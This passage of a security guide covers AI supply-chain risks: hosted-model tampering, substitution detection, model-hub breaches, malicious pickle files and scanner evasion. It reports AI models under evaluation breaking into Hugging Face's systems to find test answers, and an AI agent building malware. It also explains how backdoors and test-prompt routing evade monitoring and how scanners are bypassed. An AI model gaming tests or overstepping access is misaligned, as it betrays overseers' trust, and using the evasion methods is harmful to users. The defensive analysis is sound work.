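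Since the thieves had no keys or passwords, OpenAI warned customers about phishing but did not ask them to replace their credentials. A developer at the shop might receive an email that addresses her by name, quotes the shop's real organization number and asks her to confirm the API key on a website. If she entered it, the thief would have the key. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and recommended that customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

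Companies between an AI lab and its customers may hold more dangerous data. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, October 2026) reports that a breach of the OpenCode Console may have exposed customers' API keys for all three companies' models. Customers of such a service have to replace their keys even though the labs themselves are unharmed.

The lab itself holds the shop's most sensitive data, its customers' messages and order details. OpenAI found no evidence that intruders had reached user data in the 2026 incidents, and Mistral said they had not reached any.

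### No file to hash

A shop cannot use a hash to detect changes to a hosted model, because the shop receives only text. The lab combines the shop's message with its own instructions, runs the model on its servers and sends back the answer. If an intruder altered the weights, the instructions or the software that routes requests, the shop would have no files to check.

Hashing the answers would not work either. Models generate text partly at random, so an unchanged model can give two different answers to the same question. The underlying probabilities also vary slightly, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the requests affect each other's calculations.

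A hosted model's instructions can be changed without changing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI attributed two of them to rogue employees, and the third was a bad update. These harmful changes came from inside the company, but an intruder with an employee's credentials might be able to make them too.

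A lab may be slow to notice a problem with its own model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their worst, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. The bugs were accidental, but an attacker's change of similar size might have gone undetected for as long.

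Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a hidden instruction to call themselves LLaMA, a Meta model, and they often did. Even without that instruction, models could usually give only their family name and developer. They answered questions about technical details, such as their size, correctly less than 5% of the time.

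### Comparing answers with a reference model

Researchers have developed statistical tests for differences across many answers. They designed most of these tests to catch a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but a customer can use them to look for any change.

The basic test needs a trusted copy of the model, the *reference*. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to the reference, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ, for instance by counting how often they have the same word in the same position. To find out how much difference would arise by chance, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again, perhaps a thousand times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the two models probably differ.

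Cai and colleagues applied this test to quantized models, compressed versions that store each number less precisely. For smaller models, it detected the compressed version less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. At the threshold used, the test also flags an unchanged model 5% of the time, so a 5% detection rate is no better than chance.

Another difficulty is that honest providers run the same model with different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. They run the reference model on each answer and calculate how surprising its words are, given the probabilities that the model assigned to them. They then compute a score:

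score = (surprise of the answer − surprise the model expects) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose an answer has a surprise of 60, while the expected value under the model is 45 with a standard deviation of 5. The answer's score is 3, which is very unusual for text generated by that model. If a provider merely uses a more random setting, all its answers become somewhat more surprising, so the test first finds the setting that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For one model with ordinary user settings, the test raised an alarm if more than 5 of 200 answers scored above 3.

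Researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model) that they had classified as honest. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They also simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. The requests cost less than 16 cents, and the test also took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

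The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. In one combination, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the substitute. The test also flagged an endpoint that served the right model but openly added its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues treat such an endpoint as a special case. A customer worried about tampering would want to know about altered instructions, but could not tell from the test whether the instructions or the model had changed.

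More importantly, the tester needs the model's weights, so this method works only for models that anyone can download. Labs keep the weights of many leading models secret. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model tends to repeat characteristic mistakes. The tester records a reference endpoint's answers and later compares the suspect endpoint's answers with them. In trials on 16 endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, with no false alarms. One check of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents.

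For a closed model, the reference answers must come from a source the tester trusts, normally the lab's own service. This works for checking a reseller. But if an intruder had already altered the lab's model when the tester recorded the reference answers, the altered answers would become the standard.

Researchers have also found most signs of substitution at resellers. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial services that pass requests on to several labs, and found silent substitutions, lost context in long conversations and incorrect bills.

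The largest differences came from unofficial resellers, which sell access in countries that the labs do not serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three of them. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. These results suggest that customers often did not get the model they paid for, though Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed identity test does not prove which model produced the answers. The audit is also weak evidence about the labs' own services, which it used as the standard for comparison.

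### Watching one service over time

A customer can monitor the lab's own service by comparing the model's current answers with its earlier ones. Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely words along with the answer. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues used these probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints, sending each the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and requesting one word in return. They averaged the probabilities over 24 requests to even out normal fluctuations, then compared the result with the average from the next 24.

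Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and one was on xAI's 14. Most of the rest were at companies that host downloadable models. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the researchers could not establish how many of the changes were real or what caused them.

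Hourly checks with the method cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, and in trials the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned the probabilities it needs.

The later method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection* needs only text. It searches for prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, even at its least random setting. For example, a model might respond to some odd input with "Yes" half the time and "Sure" the other half. A tiny change in the weights can make one of those words disappear. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for an older Mistral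 model to an entirely different one.

All these tests are least likely to detect a narrow change, which an attacker would probably prefer. Suppose an intruder altered the lab's model so that it misbehaved only in messages about one brand of brakes, and that one in 10,000 ordinary prompts mentions the brand. A test with 200 ordinary prompts would have only a 2% chance of including one that mentions it. If the intruder had created this hidden behavior, or *backdoor*, by fine-tuning the model, probability tracking might still detect it, because fine-tuning tends to shift a model's probabilities on unrelated prompts too. But probability tracking would miss a rule in the lab's software that added hostile instructions only to messages about the brakes.

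Someone who controls the lab's servers could also recognize the test prompts and send them to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe. The shop can make this harder by testing with real support messages, including some about each brand it sells, instead of a published set of questions.

Cai and colleagues suggest that labs could eventually use special hardware to give customers firmer evidence of which model produced an answer. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement of what software it is running. The lab would have to adopt the hardware and accept some loss of performance. Customers would also need to know in advance which model file was genuine, because the statement would identify the file in use without showing whether it had been tampered with.

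## What could a breach of a model hub reach?

Unlike an AI lab, a model hub gives the shop the model's files, which the shop can hash, keep and compare. But Hugging Face alone hosts more than three million public models, and an intruder who could change them might reach everyone who downloads them.

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's internal systems and gained write access to some of its source code. The company found no altered models. If someone had replaced a popular model, some users would have received the new files within minutes and others would never have received them, depending mainly on whether they had pinned a version. Attackers can also misuse a hub's names and popularity rankings without breaching it.

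### What the intruder reached

OpenAI models under evaluation entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, apparently while looking for the solutions to their test. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, published a first notice that Thursday, and released a technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

A model hub faces the same risk as its users because it also has to open files from strangers. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in this processing and run code on a server. From that server, the intruder collected credentials and moved on to other internal systems.

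According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the IT company noze, ordinary configuration mistakes made the intrusion much worse. One stolen credential gave administrator rights over several groups of servers because Hugging Face had misconfigured the account behind it. The intruder also found a key that signs identity tokens. With that key it could issue new valid tokens, so making tokens short-lived would give little protection.

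| Part of Hugging Face | What the intruder did | What Hugging Face found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Accessed five datasets | Names and files suggested a link to the test |
| Other public models, datasets and Spaces (web applications that run on the hub) | Nothing that Hugging Face could find | No evidence of tampering |
| Database behind the dataset server | Read records, including search queries | No changes from the machines examined, and no bulk copying |
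| Service credentials | Took several, and opened one store of 136 keys | Controls had blocked 84 other attempts on key stores |
| Source code | Opened a few repositories and gained write permission | No unauthorized changes |
| Published packages and container images | Nothing that Hugging Face could find | All matched their expected hashes |

The details on source code and keys come from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which follows the company's statements up to mid-August. The finding about the five datasets is in the technical report's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces.

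HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two public repositories where the intruder had stored its tools and some stolen files. The company retrieved 510 of the 544 items in them, and presumably anyone else who found the repositories could have done the same.

Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. A thief would gain almost nothing from the shop's token if it only allowed downloads of public models, but if the shop publishes its own models and the token has write permission, the thief could replace those models.

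### What "no evidence of tampering" means

The intruder had permission to change source code but, as far as Hugging Face could tell, did not use it to change anything that reached users. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against merging these two facts into one reassuring sentence. Because the intruder could have changed the code, Hugging Face had to search for changes, and users depend on how well it searched.

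The check on packages and container images is the most convincing because it compared hashes, which works as long as the expected hashes come from a record the intruder could not edit. It also covered the route by which an attack could have spread fastest. A malicious release of one of Hugging Face's own packages could have spread as quickly as LiteLLM's did in March, and pinning a model to a fixed version would not have stopped it.

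For the public models, the July 16 disclosure gives the result but not the method. The method matters because searching logs for suspicious activity is less reliable than comparing hashes. In this incident, the intruder had encoded its traffic, so a simple log search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, noze reports. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding. An investigator who stopped after the simple search would have reported a much smaller theft in good faith.

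The intruder's behavior makes tampering less likely. It seems to have wanted the answers to a test, and altering a public model would not have helped it find them. Adrien Carreira, a co-author of the technical report, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that whenever the intruder sent the cloud service a destructive command, it asked the service only to simulate it. Hugging Face's conclusion is therefore probably right, but it rests partly on the intruder's aims, and a criminal with the same access might have behaved differently.

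If the shop had recorded a hash of its sorting model's weights in June, or kept an old copy of the files, it could have downloaded the model again after the breach and checked it against either one, without relying on Hugging Face. A developer with neither could read the model's change history on the hub, but that history comes from the company whose systems the intruder had entered, so an older copy from a colleague would be better evidence.

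Only Hugging Face could determine whether someone had read the shop's private datasets or copied its token from an internal server. The shop could check its account for unfamiliar activity and replace the token.

### If someone replaced a popular model

Suppose a future intruder can change hosted models and replaces the weights of the shop's sorting model at 10:00 on a Saturday. Hugging Face notices on Monday evening and restores the original. The July intruder had about the same amount of time. Several monitoring tools raised alerts over the weekend during the July intrusion, but ranked them too low for anyone to understand the full extent of the intrusion in time.

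The shop has not pinned the model. On Saturday afternoon a sale brings in more messages than usual, so the shop's hosting system starts an extra server. The new server has no copy of the model, so it downloads the replacement. The older server keeps using the original weights, which it has in memory, so for a while two customers with the same complaint may get different treatment. On Sunday night the shop updates the assistant and restarts the older server. The software checks the hub for the newest version and downloads the files that differ from its stored copy. If the shop had waited until Tuesday to restart, that server would never have received the replacement.

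Pinning to a commit identifier would have protected both servers. The older one would have kept its copy, and the extra one would have downloaded the same version as before.

| How the shop gets the model | When the replacement arrives | What removes it after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version, on a new server | At once | A restart |
| Newest version, on a running server | At the next restart, if that comes before the repair | Another restart |
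| Newest version, packed into a container image | When the pipeline next builds the image | Building and deploying a new image |
| A tag such as "v1.0.0" | As for the newest version, if the intruder moves the tag | As for the newest version |
| A commit identifier | Never, unless the shop updates the pin during those days | Changing the pin |
| The shop's own earlier copy | Never | Nothing to remove |

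A server that has already loaded the replacement keeps using the bad weights until it restarts, even after the original is restored on the hub. That may take weeks on a quiet system. The shop therefore needs to know when each of its servers last loaded the model and which version it got.

How many users receive the replacement depends mostly on how soon somebody notices it. The malicious LiteLLM release was discovered within hours because it crashed a laptop. Scanners can also look for code that steals passwords, but a model with altered weights need not run any unusual code. If a month passed before anyone became suspicious, most unpinned servers would probably have restarted at least once.

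Even with a pinned version, the shop relies on the hub to send the right files. An intruder who controlled the hub's storage might be able to send different weights under the old identifier. The shop can record the hash of the weights and check it whenever a server starts, or keep its own copy and stop downloading the model. These precautions have less of a downside for a model than for a package, because weights rarely need an urgent security fix. The shop would lose little by testing a new version of its sorting model only twice a year.

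### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker can sometimes deliver a replacement model without breaking into the hub. A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the author's account name and the model's name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an author deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a model under the full name of one the author had published.

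Suppose a startup called CycleText published the shop's sorting model as CycleText/sorter, then went out of business and deleted its account. The shop's next download would fail, and its developers would investigate. But if an attacker had already registered the name CycleText and uploaded another model called "sorter", the download would work, and the shop would be running the attacker's model.

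A sale of the company can be harder to notice. If a larger firm buys CycleText and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. The shop's program keeps working, so nobody updates the name in the code. Later the buyer deletes the empty CycleText account, and an attacker registers it. The redirect then stops, and the shop receives the attacker's files without ever having had a failed download.

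Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each test, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model containing their own code, and deployed it through the cloud service. Both times, they gained access to the environment running the model. Google's was an isolated container with limited reach, but at Microsoft they got the permissions of the machine serving the model, which could give an attacker a foothold in a customer's account. The researchers removed the harmful code afterwards.

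These customers chose a model from Google's or Microsoft's catalog and may never have visited Hugging Face. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, also listed vulnerable models. Unit 42 found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects too, sometimes in default settings or example notebooks that a developer might run without reading closely.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. Developers who download directly from the hub have to check for themselves. The warning signs are an author's page that no longer exists, or a request that leads to a different author than the one named in the code.

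Unit 42 recommends pinning a commit, keeping a copy of important models, and searching the code for every model name. Pinning works well here because an impostor's repository normally lacks the original commit, so the download fails. If the impostor has also copied the old history, the pin retrieves the original, harmless files.

### Were the 244,000 downloads real?

Attackers can also invent a name and make it look popular. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The shop might well want it, for instance to remove addresses from messages before sending them to the lab. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake that researchers found on May 7 at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models.

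The fake's description copied OpenAI's almost exactly, but it told users to download the whole repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files with server credentials. On Linux and Mac computers, this step failed silently. The shop's Linux servers would not have been infected, but a developer who tried the filter on a Windows laptop could have lost the keys to those servers.

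In less than 18 hours, the fake collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and its evidence on the likes is strong. All but ten of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits.

The evidence on downloads is less direct, but most of the 244,000 were probably automated. They averaged nearly four a second for a repository that was less than a day old. The flagged text classifier distilbert-student, which hundreds of projects use, has had about 655,000 downloads in its whole history. A simple program can request the same file thousands of times, and someone who created hundreds of accounts to like a model had good reason to run one.

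Some people surely did download it, since first place on the trending list brings real visitors. But they were infected only if they also ran the script on Windows. HiddenLayer doesn't say how many victims there were, and the download count doesn't help estimate the number.

The same attackers had probably been active for two weeks. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account, all from April 24, with a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same address. The repositories were named after models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and some of the suspected fake accounts followed the account that owned them.

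Pinning would not have helped anyone who chose the fake. The script fetched its instructions from a public website each time it ran, so the attackers could change the malware without changing any file on the hub, and comparing hashes would not have revealed the change. Following the link to the model in OpenAI's own announcement would have helped, as would noticing that the account was called Open-OSS. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it. Stolen login cookies can let a thief into an account without the password or the second proof of identity.

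### From one model to its descendants

If other people have built on a flawed model, its flaws can persist in their work after the hub removes it. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The article says more than four million models were scanned, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the same collection as four million scans of 1.4 million repositories, which would make the flagged share nearly 4%.

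Flagging a file is a much weaker finding than identifying it as malware. A flag can mean that the file contains hidden code, or only that its format or structure would permit unsafe operations. The whole-hub scan mentioned earlier found just five malicious repositories.

To see where flagged models end up, Nguyen and colleagues took the names of 16,977 of them from Protect AI's database in January 2026. They searched the code on GitHub and in Spaces for exactly those names, and checked which of the GitHub projects also publish software packages. They looked for derived models using a Hugging Face label where uploaders state which model they started from.

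Only 136 of the flagged models, or 0.8%, had served as the base for another model, and together they had 419 direct descendants. Four models accounted for 206 of these, almost half: YOLO11, which recognizes objects in images, had 100, BARTBana_v5 had 50, medalpaca-7b had 32 and distilbert-student had 24. The other 132 averaged fewer than two each.

Downloads were even more concentrated. The 24 models based on distilbert-student received 11,925 of the 419 descendants' 22,963 downloads, or 52%. These figures cover only the descendants of flagged models, so they do not show how concentrated downloads are across the hub. Four parents account for half of these descendants, so a security team could cover that half by examining four models, and an attacker could reach it by tampering with them.

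A breach could reach further through packages. Nguyen and colleagues found 68 flagged models in projects that publish a total of 185 packages, mostly container images. One of these projects, the office automation tool Activepieces, uses distilbert-student in a plug-in. A company that installs Activepieces may depend on distilbert-student without anyone there having heard of the model.

Flaws seem to pass from parent to descendant less often than one might expect. Of the 419 descendants, 43 were flagged themselves. The true number is probably higher, since Hugging Face's scanners had not examined most of the 24 models based on distilbert-student, only four of which had moved to the safer safetensors format. Similarly, of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Most of the flaws therefore seem to have entered with the derived model's own files.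 This is somewhat uncertain, because uploaders fill in the parent labels themselves and may omit them.

Whether tampering with a model passes to its descendants depends on the kind of tampering. Fine-tuning software loads the parent model and saves the result in a new file. Code hidden in the parent's file can run on the machine doing the fine-tuning, but it is not normally copied into the new file. Altered weights carry over, at least in part, because fine-tuning starts from them.

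Repairing a parent model usually does not repair the models derived from it. If Hugging Face removed distilbert-student, its 24 descendants would stay online, each with its own copy of the weights. The exceptions are derived models called *adapters*, which contain only the changes and load the parent separately. An adapter that isn't pinned to a specific version of the parent would therefore receive both a malicious replacement and the later repair.

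The shop's fine-tuned sorting model is a descendant too. If the shop records which commit of the parent it started from, it can later check whether that version was compromised. If so, it will have to fine-tune again from a clean one.

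## How can a downloaded model run code on the machine that loads it?

Besides the weights and the configuration file, the shop's sorting model comes with files that determine how the program splits a customer's message into pieces the model can process, and it may include Python programs. Before the model can sort anything, a library on the shop's server, the *loader*, has to read these files and assemble a working model.

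An attacker has three ways to run code on a machine that loads a downloaded model. The weights may be in pickle, a format whose files contain instructions as well as numbers, and loading the file runs those instructions. The configuration may point to a Python program, which the loader runs if the user allows it. Or the loader may have a flaw that lets such a program run even if the user refuses.

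### A file of instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save and restore objects. An object such as a trained model has many parts of different kinds, so pickle stores a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out those instructions when someone loads the file.

Some of the instructions call functions. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025), a programmer can choose which function Python calls during rebuilding and what inputs it receives. For example, a file might restore a *tensor*, the grid of numbers that holds a model's weights, by calling a function that reads the numbers from disk.

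But the file's author can choose almost any function, including one that has nothing to do with the model. Suppose a file contains these instructions:

1. Find Python's "print" function.
2. Take the text "Hello from the file".
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Return the result as the restored object.

A developer who loaded this file as a model would see the greeting on her screen, because loading it carries out its instructions, and the third is a function call. An attacker would replace "print" with a function that starts another program. Inspecting the restored object wouldn't help, because by then Python has already made the call.

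### Safetensors and its limits

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer format. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so nobody could write the greeting example in it.

Safetensors protects only against code in the weights file. The same repository can still contain Python programs and a malicious configuration. When developers convert a model to safetensors, they often keep the pickle version for older software, and a program might load that one instead. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

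Loading a safetensors file also doesn't verify that its weights are genuine. Altered weights, which the next section covers, fit the format equally well. A data-only format doesn't rule out malware altogether either, as *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) shows for GGUF, which a later section discusses.

Pickle is still common among older models. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 45% of them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle in only 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

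The later sample leaves out every older model that people still download, so the two figures for pickle's share, 45% and 9%, are not directly comparable. Still, most developers of new models seem to avoid the format. A team that chooses a new language model will probably get safetensors, while one that chooses a five-year-old text classifier may well get pickle. Some new models also come as pickle files, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

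### Code that the configuration points to

Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for loading language models, includes the code for common model designs. Researchers who invent a new design can put its code in a Python file in their repository. The "auto_map" field in the configuration file specifies which file Transformers imports, and importing a Python file runs it.

The Transformers library is supposed to run a downloaded model's code only if the user sets "trust_remote_code" to True. With that setting, loading a model is as risky as running a stranger's program. If the user hasn't pinned the model to a commit identifier, they also accept whatever Python code the model's owner uploads later.

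ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that used this route, which the security company JFrog found in November 2026. On November 24 a new account uploaded a fake model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Its configuration pointed to Python files that collected passwords, keys and other secrets from the machine. The repository also contained the same code in two pickle files. A third attempt to run code was in the *chat template*, a small text program that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects.

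Up-to-date software with default settings would have stopped all three. PyTorch, the library that most often reads pickle weights, has blocked unfamiliar function calls by default since version 2.6. Transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment, but some servers that host models do not, so the template could have worked on those servers.

Five hours later the same account uploaded another fake, "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights. Its malicious code was in ordinary Python files. Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning, presumably because they look for dangerous pickle files and there were none. A user who took the missing warning as approval and allowed custom code would have run the malicious code.

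The malware sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers would not have prevented this, since a machine that downloads models must be able to reach Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these machines download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims other than the attacker. Within 14 seconds of the first upload, the malware ran on the machine that created it and published that machine's API key and database password. From this evidence, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the models. It did not identify the person directing the agent.

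### When the user has already refused

In 2026 researchers also found flaws that let a model's code run on machines where the user had left "trust_remote_code" off. Pluto Security disclosed one in Transformers on June 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). An attacker could name another repository in one field of a model's configuration file, and Transformers would download and run code from that repository. Pluto's researchers wrote that this required no special flags and produced no warnings, according to Underhill's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026).

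Sources differ on which versions had the flaw. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) gives 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, while *PT-2026-42943 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (Positive Technologies, 2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Version 5.3.0 contains the fix.

Hugging Face released the fixed version, 5.3.0, on March 3 without mentioning the flaw, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Withholding the details gives users time to update before attackers learn them, but users who don't know about a security fix have little reason to hurry. A cooldown would also have delayed 5.3.0, as it would any ordinary release. In June, after the disclosure, people were still downloading vulnerable versions 7 to 8 million times a week, about a quarter of all installations.

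The attack requires a malicious configuration file, so a team that keeps loading the same pinned, harmless model isn't exposed. A developer who tries out many unfamiliar classifiers is at much greater risk, and may well be working on a laptop that stores a lot of credentials.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes another flaw in Transformers 5.2.0, which affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. When loading LightGlue, Transformers took the "trust_remote_code" setting from the model's own configuration file, even if the user had chosen otherwise, so an attacker could allow the model's code to run without the user's consent.

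Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had a similar problem. It checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker could try to give the two steps different inputs. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zafran found several ways to do this. In one, Diffusers requested the configuration file twice, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the first copy. An attacker who changed the file between the two requests could get code past the check.

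The timing attack had a window of only 0.3 seconds and worked only the first time a machine downloaded the model. But the owner of a popular repository could post the malicious file briefly, restore the original, and catch any users who happened to be downloading at that moment. Other variants needed no timing, and one worked on a copy of the model already stored on the user's machine. Hugging Face fixed them in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on May 1, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Pinning the model would have prevented the timing attack, because both requests would have returned the same version.

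Libraries from outside Hugging Face have the problem too. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in Keras, another machine-learning library, that let code run from its supposedly safe file format even with "safe mode" turned on. After the disclosure, Hugging Face added a detection rule from one of its scanning partners, but other scanners on the hub still missed such files weeks later.

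### Why a list of forbidden functions is never complete

Hugging Face scans pickle files with several tools, including PickleScan. Such a scanner reads a file's instructions without running them, notes which functions they would call, and looks up the names in a list. ModelScan, another scanner, has a list of forbidden functions and flags any file that uses one. Fickling has a list of permitted functions and flags any file that uses a function not on it. PickleScan uses both kinds of list.

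A scanner can forbid the few Python functions whose main purpose is to run arbitrary code or commands, but large libraries contain many helper functions that call one of them internally. A model file can call a helper that the scanner doesn't forbid and get the same effect. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) used automated analysis and a language model to search Python's own libraries and popular add-ons for such helpers. They found 133 that an attacker could use. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them.

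A scanner also has to find the instructions before it can check them. Machine-learning libraries often pack pickle data inside compressed files or archives, and each library unpacks them in its own way. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways in which five libraries open pickle data, and all the scanners missed 19 of them. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop or crash on a file that loads normally, and seven of these worked on every scanner.

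Scanner developers have since responded unevenly. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that six of eight scanners now detect one of Liu and colleagues' examples. But when Qin and colleagues gave ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling seven files that used the overlooked loading routes, none of the three could scan any of them.

An attacker can also get around a list of permitted functions by replacing the code behind a permitted name and having the model file call it. Pradhan and colleagues' strongest attack, which worked this way, evaded detection in 63% of their tests across ten scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loading. The scanners did not check whether the Python installation was intact. The replacement code can come packaged with the model, so a developer who takes only the weights file from an unfamiliar repository, and none of its accompanying code,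 makes this kind of attack harder.

### The cost of false alarms

Stricter lists catch more malware but also flag more harmless models. For instance, Python's "getattr" function looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but the image-recognition model YOLO11 uses it to find one of its own components, so finding "getattr" in a model isn't enough to tell whether the model is malicious.

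Scan results on Hugging Face are hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues found results for 8,859 recent pickle files, of which 2,998, about a third, were labeled "caution" and another 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected those 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that tries to assess how a file uses each function. It uses the real loading software to find the pickle data, then works through the instructions symbolically, recording each sensitive call without making it. It discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies them by whether they appear to rebuild a model or carry out an attack. The researchers compared DITTO with the older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

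| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner managed to scan. PickleScan's 0% therefore excludes the seven malicious files with overlooked loading routes, because PickleScan gave no result for them. A careful user would treat an unscanned file as unsafe.

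DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model that makes the final decision. It made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also hide text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence that it would resist a determined attacker. The test files also didn't include Pradhan and colleagues' attack. DITTO skips functions on PyTorch's permitted list, so it might miss an attack that replaces one of them.

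False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. Digregorio and colleagues tested 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and found 23 malicious ones, about one in 3,400. A scanner that wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files in that collection would raise about 22,000 false alarms, compared with about 550 at DITTO's rate. The real numbers might be lower, because Qin and colleagues' harmless files included some known to be difficult for scanners. Still, nobody at the shop would investigate thousands of warnings, and people who see mostly false ones learn to ignore them.

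### Restricting what a file may do

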